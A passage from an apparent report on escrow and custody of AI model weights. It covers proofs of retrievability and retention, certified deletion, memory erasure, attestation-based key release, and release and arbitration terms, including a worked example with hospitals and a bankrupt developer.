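To run a check, the developer asks the custodian for the values stored at the positions of some sentinels. The custodian cannot tell sentinels from encrypted weights, so it cannot keep the sentinels and delete the rest. If it deletes a fifth of the file, it will lose about a fifth of the sentinels too. Juels and Kaliski call it strongly counterintuitive that the sentinels prove the file exists even though the developer generates them independently of the file's contents.

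The redundant blocks make it possible to recover lost data. If three blocks contain the numbers 5, 8 and 2, the developer can add a fourth containing their sum, 15. Anyone who loses the 8 can recover it by subtracting 5 and 2 from 15. Reed-Solomon codes extend this idea to many losses at once. Juels and Kaliski use one that adds 32 blocks to every 223 and can correct up to 16 damaged blocks in each group of 255. The shuffling hides which blocks belong to the same group. A dishonest custodian that knew this could destroy one whole group and leave everything else alone, and spot checks would rarely reveal the damage.

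In the paper's worked example, a 2-gigabyte file grows by about 15 percent and includes a million sentinels. The developer asks for 1,000 of them at a time, which allows a daily check for almost three years. If the custodian has damaged half a percent of the file, each check has at least a 71 percent chance of revealing it, and the chance that 12 checks all miss it is below one in a million. The chance that this much damage makes the file unrecoverable is below 1 in 200,000.

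Sentinels run out because each one works only once. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) describes a scheme that avoids this limit by attaching a tag to every block. The real mathematics is more complicated, but small numbers show the idea. Suppose the developer picks a secret multiplier, 3, and a secret number for each block, 5 and 8. If the blocks contain 10 and 4, their tags are 3 × 10 + 5 = 35 and 3 × 4 + 8 = 20. The custodian stores the blocks and the tags, and the developer keeps only its secrets.

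Later, the developer asks the custodian to double the first block and add the second, then do the same with the tags. The custodian answers 24 and 90. The developer multiplies 24 by 3, adds 2 × 5 + 8, and also gets 90, so it accepts the answer without looking at either block. The developer picks new multipliers for each check so the custodian can't reuse old answers. In the real scheme, the question and the answer are each slightly longer than a kilobit, however large the file is.

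A hash tree lets outsiders do the checking because it needs no secrets. The developer hashes every block, then repeatedly joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any block changes the root. To prove it has a particular block, the custodian supplies the block and the neighboring hash at each level, and the checker recomputes the root.

Tadi, Gopalachari and colleagues (2026), in *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts*, built such a system for cloud storage. They designed it to record the root on Ethereum, a public blockchain, so that neither the storage company nor the auditor could change the root unnoticed. With 10,000 stored objects, checking one took 14 hashes and about 10 milliseconds. In tests on a local copy of the blockchain software, the system found every object they had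 altered or deleted and raised no false alarms.

Their auditor downloads each object it checks and so sees its contents. This would be unacceptable for readable weights. It may be a concern even for encrypted ones, because an auditor who downloaded 460 random megabytes every month for thirty years would end up with about 8 percent of a 2-terabyte file. Tags avoid most of this exposure, and Tadi and colleagues cite earlier schemes that also mask the custodian's answers so that the auditor learns nothing about the data.

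### Two terabytes in two million blocks

Suppose a custodian holds 2 terabytes of weights in two million blocks of one megabyte each. A hash-tree proof for one block needs 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. The developer checks 460 random blocks, the number that Ateniese and colleagues use in an example with a much smaller file. By the sampling rule from the arrival tests, the chance of detecting damage depends on the share of damaged blocks and hardly at all on file size.

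| Damaged blocks | Share of the file | Chance that 460 random checks find damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005% | 0.02% |
| 200 | 0.01% | 4.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 37% |
| 20,000 | 1% | 99% |

The check would almost certainly catch a custodian that deleted 1 percent of the file to save space. But even monthly checks for thirty years would have only about an 8 percent chance of detecting the loss of a single one-megabyte block. A block that size holds about half a million weights, a tiny part of a model with a trillion, but if the lost block belongs to the tokenizer, the whole model may be unusable. The developer should therefore have the custodian check small essential files, such as the tokenizer, in full every time.

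Small losses are harder to catch than large ones, but redundancy lets the developer repair most of them. Juels and Kaliski's code increases the deposit to about 2.3 terabytes. The hash tree shows which blocks are damaged, so the code can replace up to 32 of the 255 blocks in a group. If 1 percent of the blocks are damaged at random, a group loses between two and three on average, so the developer can almost always rebuild the whole file.

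In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, the longer version of their paper, Ateniese and colleagues express this as a formula. An attack succeeds only if it destroys data and nobody notices, so

P(success) = P(damage) × (1 − P(detection)).

They found that, with reasonable settings, adding redundancy cut the chance of a successful attack from about one in a hundred to one in ten billion.

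Because the file is shuffled, a hospital that receives it from escrow needs the secret order as well as the decryption key, so the developer should divide both among the key holders. The holders also need separate checks, because a proof about the encrypted file does not show whether they still have their shares. Juels and Kaliski mention a scheme by Shah and colleagues in which an auditor checks that a company has both the encrypted file and the key.

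Even a custodian that passes every check can refuse to hand over the file, as Juels and Kaliski acknowledge. A failed check, meanwhile, does not prove cheating. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for verifying AI agreements, the parties cannot tell from a mismatched hash alone whether someone cheated, a stray particle flipped a bit or the checking software made a mistake. False alarms will soon make the agreement unworkable if the parties treat every mismatch as a breach, but routinely excusing mismatches can let cheating go unnoticed. A custody agreement should therefore set out what happens after a failed check, such as a full check within a few days and then an inspection of the drive.

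### Proof of retention

A 2026 proposal for "proof of retention" would apply these methods to retired models without a custodian. The developer would keep the file, register its fingerprint when archiving the model, and regularly publish a short proof that it still held the matching file. Storage would cost about $10,000 over thirty years, well under 0.1 percent of the cost of training. The proposal's analogy is anesthesia, which people trust partly because it has worked so many times before. A long public record of proofs might earn similar trust, perhaps even from future models, that the developer will preserve its models. A limitation stated in the proposal is that a developer could register a file of zeros, so an outside auditor would have to confirm that the fingerprint belongs to a real model.

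If Anthropic deleted a model it had promised to preserve, outsiders would have no way to tell. Published proofs of retention would let them check that the model is still held. These proofs take few resources to produce, and Anthropic could start publishing them without finding a custodian or negotiating a contract.

The proposal calls the method strictly safer than escrow because it creates no new copy, but this holds only for theft, and even there an encrypted deposit with a divided key adds very little risk. The method doesn't protect against loss, because detecting a loss helps only if someone has another copy to restore. If the developer went bankrupt, a buyer could delete the model, and the public would learn about it only when the proofs stopped. If a court or government ordered the developer to delete the model, the developer would have to comply. A custodian could receive the same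 order, but it might not have to obey if it were in another country.

Proof of retention therefore suits Anthropic's promise for as long as the company exists, but it would not help a hospital, which still could not obtain the model. If a developer was supposed to give up a dangerous model, the proof would show that it still had the file. A developer that wants a retired model to outlast the company could publish proofs itself and also deposit a copy with a custodian, which would publish the same kind of proof for that copy.

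### Why no test can rule out another copy

A proof of retrievability shows that at least one copy exists. Bohli, Karame and their co-authors describe extensions in which a storage company proves that it holds extra replicas. These extensions raise the minimum number of copies shown to exist, but no proof of this kind sets a maximum.

Refiners stamp each large gold bar with a serial number, and a vault keeps a list of the numbers and weights. Venezuela's 31 tonnes in London would come to roughly 2,500 bars. An auditor who finds them all on the shelf knows that none of them is in another vault at that moment. A dishonest owner of two vaults could still move the same bars overnight and have them counted twice, but the auditor can prevent this by counting both vaults at once. Simultaneous counting does not help with a file, because both vaults can have the whole file at the same time.

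*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) makes a similar comparison with a locked safe. Someone who returns a safe without ever having had the key can no longer read what is inside, but someone who returns an encrypted file may have kept a copy and can read it if the key ever leaks. A deletion certificate for an ordinary file therefore shows at most that the holder deleted one copy (*Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion*, 2020).

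Broadbent and Islam show that quantum physics lets a recipient prove it has deleted an encrypted message. The sender stores the encrypted message in particles that the recipient generally cannot copy. The recipient can measure the particles in a way that produces a deletion certificate but destroys the information needed to read the message. If the certificate is correct, the recipient cannot recover the message even after learning the key.

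Later work has made the method more practical. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) describes how someone with an ordinary computer could upload data to a quantum server and later have it erased. But according to *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026), existing schemes that avoid idealized assumptions are significantly inefficient.

A developer could reduce the quantum storage needed by protecting only the key this way, since a key is a few dozen bytes long. The custodian would still have to preserve fragile quantum states for years. The guarantee would also end the first time the custodian ran the model, because running it requires readable weights, which are ordinary data. It would never cover the copy the developer made during training.

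### Secure erasure

A more practical test, called a proof of secure erasure, checks one machine at a time. A verifier has the machine fill its memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of that data. If the machine returns them all, it has almost no room left for anything else.

During an erasure check, a machine could keep the weights and get its answers from another computer. Older methods therefore required the verifier to isolate the machine, for example by jamming its signals or putting it in a metal cage. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) replaces isolation with a time limit on each answer, which is too short for a distant computer to reply.

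Researchers designed these methods to remove malware from small, cheap devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven of them on three such devices and found that none was best in every setting. It also distinguishes this kind of erasure from permanent destruction, which has to withstand forensic examination of the hardware.

AI servers have far more memory. *Memory Wipes*, by an engineer writing as samdorey, reports experiments with Nvidia H200 chips. Sending enough random data to fill a rack would take two to three hours, so the machine generates the data itself from a short seed. The calculation has to be slow enough that a cheater cannot delete a piece of the data and recompute it on request. The processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in the one millisecond allowed for an answer, but recreating a missing piece would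 take at least 65,536.

From these tests, samdorey estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes. Wiping the disks as well could take more than 24 hours. The verifier must wipe everything at once, because otherwise the operator could move the data from one disk to another ahead of the wipe, like the gold bars moved overnight.

The wiping software also takes up space, which samdorey hopes to reduce to less than 1 gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte) per system. One machine could not hide a 2-terabyte model in that much unwiped space, but about 1,900 machines in a large data center could hide it between them. A single machine could easily hide a 32-byte key, which would be enough to recover the model if an encrypted copy existed elsewhere.

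Secure erasure seems most useful for expensive servers that the custodian wants to reuse, for example after using them to run a model for hospitals during an interruption. Drives are cheap, so the custodian could shred them in front of witnesses. Neither method would reveal whether someone had already taken a drive.

### Sealed hardware, logs and inspections

Nobody can prove that no other copy exists, so a more realistic aim is to make other copies useless. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes memory that only one trusted part of a chip can read or write. If such a chip created the decryption key and never released it, only that chip could decrypt the weights, even if someone copied the encrypted files. The chip would then be the closest equivalent to a numbered gold bar, because an inspector could check its serial number.

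The custodian would need a second chip in case the first broke, and an attack like TEE.fail might extract the key from either. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore does not rely on seals or hardware keys alone. The chip also cannot show that the developer deleted the readable weights after encrypting them.

Logs can provide evidence of whether a copy of the model left a particular building during a particular period. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) builds on proposals to monitor a data center's traffic from outside its computers, so that no one has to trust the operator's software. If taps covered every cable, their records could show that nothing as large as the model had left over the network. The custodian should send the developer a hash of each day's log, so that the developer can detect any later changes to it. Someone could still carry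 out a drive, so the building would also need searches at the door.

Inspectors might do better to look for machines that could run a secret copy than for the copy itself, which fits in a pocket. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes checks that AI chips have not gone to undeclared data centers. However, a 2-terabyte model needs only about 25 chips, which would fit in four servers. A company could hide four servers fairly easily, though it could not serve millions of customers with them.

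A clean inspection should therefore change people's minds only a little. Suppose that there is a 20 percent chance that a developer has kept a secret copy, and that an inspection would find 30 percent of such copies. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance that a copy exists falls only to

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15 percent.

Employees may know about copies that inspectors would miss. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs, which need no new technology, to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. A reward for reporting a hidden copy, and legal protection for the person who reports it, would be worth including in any agreement about a dangerous model.

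Scher and Thiergart also suggest using strong security to keep weights from leaving a data center, and then monitoring the center closely. This works best if it starts when training does, because once engineers have kept the weights on their laptops, no later test can show that every copy is gone. If engineers have never been able to take the weights out, the developer can list the copies inside and destroy all but the one it deposits. The custodian of a dangerous model should therefore ask for the developer's access records from the start of training before it accepts the deposit as the only copy.

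## Releasing or returning the deposit

A custodian may have to return the weights to the developer or hand them to a beneficiary. It may also let the beneficiary run the model without seeing the weights. The difference between handing over the weights and only allowing their use matters most when the custodian makes a mistake. It can withdraw a hospital's permission to run the model the next day, but if it gives the hospital a readable file too early, nobody can confirm that every copy is gone, even if a judge orders the hospital to delete the file.

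### Giving the file back

The owner of a special deposit can ask for it back at any time, but an escrow agent normally also needs the beneficiary's consent to return a deposit. Iron Mountain's 2016 escrow form, in a meeting file of Louisiana's Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget (2018), lets the depositor remove material only if both sides agree in writing. Iron Mountain may end the agreement after the first year on 60 days' notice. If the two sides do not jointly name a successor, Iron Mountain returns physical material to the depositor and erases electronic material. It destroys any physical material it cannot return. Under SourceFile's *SourceFlex Software Escrow Agreement* (2000), the agent destroys a deposit if it cannot find the depositor within 90 days of the agreement's end.

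These rules suit source code that several companies still have. But the custodian might hold the only copy of a retired model, and under these rules that copy could be destroyed because the developer had disappeared. Naming a successor in advance would prevent this, though destruction is a sensible default for a dangerous model.

SourceFile's standard terms make it the owner of the disks it receives, though not of their contents, so a developer that relied on the bailment of a sealed drive would have given up ownership of the drive. Iron Mountain's standard terms require anyone who deposits an encrypted file to deposit the key as well. Iron Mountain would then hold both the file and the key, which threshold sharing is meant to prevent.

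### Handing over the file or letting someone run it

In ordinary software escrow, release means handing over the file. Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* (2020) gives the customer an irrevocable license to use the released material, but only to maintain the service it had paid for. The customer must keep the material confidential but may sublicense it freely. A hospital with those rights could pass a model's weights to several contractors, and the weights could then be stolen from any of them. SourceFile's form requires the customer to destroy the material if the license ends, but compliance depends on the customer's honesty.

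In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, published a draft open standard for letting customers run a model without being able to read its weights. The standard is called the Weight Custody Manifest. OPAQUE wrote it for developers whose customers insist on using their own machines, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. It works as follows:

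1. The developer and the custodian sign a manifest, a file that identifies the weights and lists the programs allowed to run them. The list gives each program's measurement, a fingerprint of the software. The manifest also states what evidence the hardware must supply.
2. A machine that wants to run the model asks the custodian's key broker, the service that releases the key, for a challenge that works only once.
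3. The machine's processor produces an attestation that covers the challenge, the measurement of the running program and a temporary public key. The manifest can require evidence from the AI chip as well.
4. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, whether anyone has revoked them, whether the evidence is fresh and whether the measurement is on the list.
5. If everything passes, the broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key, so that only the approved machine can read it.
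6. The machine must renew its permission at set intervals. If it misses a renewal, it must stop running the model and wipe the key.

The one-time challenge stops a thief from reusing old evidence. The temporary key stops a thief who forwards an approved machine's evidence from decrypting the reply. The broker must also have its own record of the correct manifest. Otherwise, an attacker could write and sign a manifest approving their own program and send it with the request.

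An escrow would need two additions. First, the custodian should be able to renew the model's permission to run without the developer's approval. Otherwise the model would stop if the developer failed, just when the hospitals needed it. Hourly renewals would let the custodian stop misuse within an hour, but a fault at the broker lasting an afternoon would also cut off the hospitals. An interval of a day or two seems reasonable for paperwork.

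The agreement should also name someone who can approve software updates if the developer goes bankrupt, such as an engineering firm that both sides trust. A security patch changes a program's measurement, so the broker will reject the patched version until the developer and the custodian approve it. A bankrupt developer may have nobody left to sign.

### What the tests cover

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on separate AMD and Intel confidential-computing servers hosted in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. The match is evidence that others can reproduce the software, but it doesn't show that the software is secure.

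All 91 cases in the public test suite pass, but they test the protocol's logic with synthetic certificates and don't cover the cryptographic checks on GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's calculations. The public demonstration runs the broker and the requesting machine inside one ordinary program, with invented evidence and a placeholder key.

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE describes a hardware test in which the broker released the placeholder key to a program with an approved measurement and refused it to one with a changed measurement. Siddique calls the test suite a self-test, not independent certification. The public evidence therefore supports the standard's decision rules, but the evidence that the standard works on real chips comes from OPAQUE itself. A custodian would have to repeat the hardware test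 on the machines it planned to use.

Even a successful hardware test would leave some ways for the weights to get out. A measurement identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. Somebody has to read the code, because the developer and the custodian could approve a program that can export the weights.

Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, plans to publish all the software that runs models in its Model Vault service, so that independent auditors can check that the software does not log, export or leak data. Cohere aims to protect its customers' data, but auditors could likewise review a custodian's program for ways to export weights.

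Stolen hardware keys are harder to deal with. Pogorelec points out that no one can tell from a valid signature whether it came from the real chip or from an attacker who had extracted the chip's key. The broker would therefore send the model's key to the attacker. To reduce this risk, the approved machines should be in the custodian's guarded building, not the hospital's.

Renewal also depends partly on trust. Siddique notes that a program can record that it has wiped a key while the key is still in the machine's memory. Permission to run a model therefore lapses in practice only if the wiping works.

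### Writing the release conditions

Some customers want protection only against insolvency. According to *Our contracts and service*, the British trade body techUK offers one contract limited to insolvency and a flexible one in which the parties choose the release events. The wording of these events matters. SourceFile's form allows release after any event that shows "with reasonable certainty the inability or unwillingness" of the depositor to meet its obligations. Lawyers could argue for months about whether a developer struggling to raise money had reached that point.

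Escrow London's release terms are more specific. They include a support failure that the developer does not fix within 10 business days of a complaint, a bankruptcy case that remains open after 60 days, and a sale of the software after which the buyer does not offer similar protection within 60 days. The last of these would be useful in a sale like Character.AI's, though a bankruptcy court might not enforce it.

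Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* suggests further release conditions for AI, such as withdrawal of a model without enough notice, a price increase above an agreed limit, or performance that stays below agreed benchmarks. Performance is harder to check than price because a model's answers vary, so the agreement would have to fix the questions, the number of runs and the passing score. A frontier developer is very unlikely to agree to hand over its weights if it raises its prices, but it might agree to let customers run the old model for six months while they move to another.

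To detect an interruption, the parties could hire an outside company to send the service a test request every five minutes. The hospitals could run the deposited model if at least 90 percent of these requests failed over 72 hours. The custodian would only have to check whether at least 778 of the 864 requests had failed. The agreement should exclude failures on the hospitals' own network and suspensions for unpaid bills.

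### Notice, objection and arbitration

Under Escrow London's template, an officer of the customer swears a declaration that a release event has occurred. The agent emails a copy to the developer, which has 10 business days to object. If the developer does not object, the agent must make the deposit available within another 10 business days. SourceFile's form gives the developer 30 days to object.

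These periods are too long for an interruption like the shutdown of Fable 5. Under Escrow London's terms, a customer who complained on June 12, 2026, would have had to give Anthropic until June 26 to fix the problem. The objection period would then have run until July 10, and the agent could have taken until July 24 to deliver. Fable 5 returned on July 1, so Anthropic could have certified that the problem was over. Permission to run a model can start before the objection period ends, because the custodian can withdraw that permission if the objection succeeds.

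Both forms treat silence as consent. This is risky if the developer has failed and nobody reads its email, so the custodian should also notify the bankruptcy trustee and any major lender. For a dangerous model, silence should count as a refusal.

To block a release, the developer only has to certify that the event did not occur or that it has fixed the problem. The agent then waits for joint instructions or a ruling and does not investigate who is right. Escrow London has no duty to check the facts in either side's papers, and its liability is limited to a year's fees.

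SourceFile may act on an email from anyone who appears to have authority, and its form treats every employee of either side as authorized. The objection period gives the real depositor a chance to stop a forged request, but for frontier weights the custodian should also phone an authorized person to confirm the request.

If the developer objects, either side can ask Escrow London to appoint an independent arbitrator. The parties have 10 business days to submit their documents. The arbitrator then decides, without a hearing, only whether a release event existed when the developer objected. The loser pays the arbitrator's fees. This procedure is a good model for weights because it keeps the dispute from expanding to the whole relationship, but the template sets no deadline for the ruling. A custody agreement should add one, perhaps five days for permission to run the weights and longer for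 handing them over.

The agent can also hand the dispute to a court through interpleader, in which the holder of disputed property asks a judge to decide who should have it. SourceFile may do this as soon as the developer objects. Escrow London may do it when someone sues or threatens to sue, and may leave the deposit with the clerk of the court. Because a courthouse is a poor place to keep a frontier model, the agreement should let the custodian ask the court to rule but require the weights to stay encrypted in the vault.

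### A disputed release in a bankruptcy

Suppose a group of hospitals uses a frontier model for its paperwork, and the developer has deposited the weights with a custodian. The hospitals' license took effect when they signed the agreement, and it lets them run the model at the custodian's site after a 72-hour outage.

On day 1, the developer enters bankruptcy and a trustee takes charge. The hospitals demand release of the weights that morning. The custodian refuses because the service still works and the parties, following the usual advice, did not make bankruptcy alone a release condition. On day 10, the developer's cloud company shuts down the servers over an unpaid bill. On day 13, the hospitals send a sworn notice with the monitoring records.

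The trustee objects that a buyer will probably restart the service within weeks and that a release would lower the sale price. Neither objection matters to the arbitrator, who decides only whether the service was down for 72 hours. The records show that it was. The trustee also argues that the automatic stay, which stops people from taking a bankrupt company's property, forbids the release. The hospitals reply that section 365(n) protects their right to use the deposited copy. A bankruptcy judge has to settle this dispute, and in this example the ruling takes 30 days.

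The custodian should not defy a possible stay, so the hospitals ask the judge for temporary permission to run the model. Whether the judge should grant it depends on how likely the hospitals are to be right and on the harm from wrongly granting or wrongly refusing permission. If the hospitals lose $200,000 a day without the model, wrongly refusing permission for 30 days would cost them $6 million.

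If they are not entitled to run the model, letting them do so for 30 days would cost the estate the fees for that use, which come to $600,000 at, say, $20,000 a day. The weights could also be stolen, and at the 2 percent a year assumed earlier for a running site, the risk over 30 days is about 0.16 percent. If a leak would cut the model's sale price by $120 million, the expected loss from theft is about $200,000, which brings the total to about $800,000.

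Handing over the readable weights would be much more expensive. Suppose it, too, would cut the sale price by $120 million, because bidders could not be sure the model was still secret.

If *p* is the chance that the hospitals are entitled to a release, *W* the cost of a wrongful release and *R* the cost of a wrongful refusal, then refusing costs *pR* on average and releasing costs (1 − *p*)*W*. Releasing is cheaper when

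*p* > *W* / (*W* + *R*).

| What the hospitals receive | Cost of a wrongful release | Cost of a wrongful refusal | Release if the chance they are entitled exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable weights | $120 million | $6 million | 95% |
| Permission to run the model | $0.8 million | $6 million | 12% |

With these invented figures, the judge should let the hospitals run the model even if their case looks fairly weak, but should be nearly certain before ordering a handover. The calculation leaves out harm to patients from delays, which would favor letting the hospitals run the model, and harm to the public from a leak, which weighs most heavily against a handover. The judge could protect the estate by requiring the hospitals to set aside $800,000 in case they lose. They should be willing to, since 30 days without the model would cost them far more.

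Suppose the judge grants temporary permission and later rules for the hospitals, and a buyer restarts the service on day 60. The custodian then stops renewing permission, and the hospitals go back to the ordinary service. No customer has seen the weights of the buyer's model. If nobody had bought the model, the hospitals could have kept using it at the custodian's site for as long as their license lasted and they could pay for the machines.

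### Rehearsing the release

The hospitals' plan fails if the deposit proves incomplete on day 13. Escrow London's template has the developer promise that the deposit is sufficient, but that promise is worth little if the developer is bankrupt. The agent runs its own tests but does not guarantee that the deposit will work.

Rehearsing a release can reveal gaps while the developer is still there to fill them. Codekeeper warns that an AI deposit can pass its file checks and still fail because some weights are missing, the training data refers to files stored elsewhere, or the settings depend on one company's platform. Rebuilding the model when the deposit arrives should catch many of these problems, but it does not test whether the people and services needed for a release are ready.

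Once a year, the custodian could announce a pretend outage. The hospitals would send their notice, the developer would object, and a stand-in arbitrator would rule. The key holders would then supply their shares, and the hospitals would use the released model on a day of old paperwork, without help from the developer's engineers. This might reveal that a key holder has lost its share, that a certificate has expired, or that a driver update has changed a measurement, causing the broker to refuse the machine. The hospitals might also discover that they need licenses for other companies' software. Under Escrow London's template, the customer must obtain those licenses itself after release, which could take weeks.

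The rehearsal should include a refusal and a lapse in permission. The custodian could submit an altered program to confirm that the broker rejects it, then stop renewing permission and check that the model stops and the key is no longer in memory.

Each rehearsal with the real weights makes them readable for a while. At a risk of 2 percent a year, one day adds about 0.005 percent, which seems acceptable for the chance to find a missing tokenizer. The staff can practice the notices and key sharing more often with a small public model. They should also time a full release, because if it takes nine days, the hospitals need to be able to do their paperwork by hand for that long.
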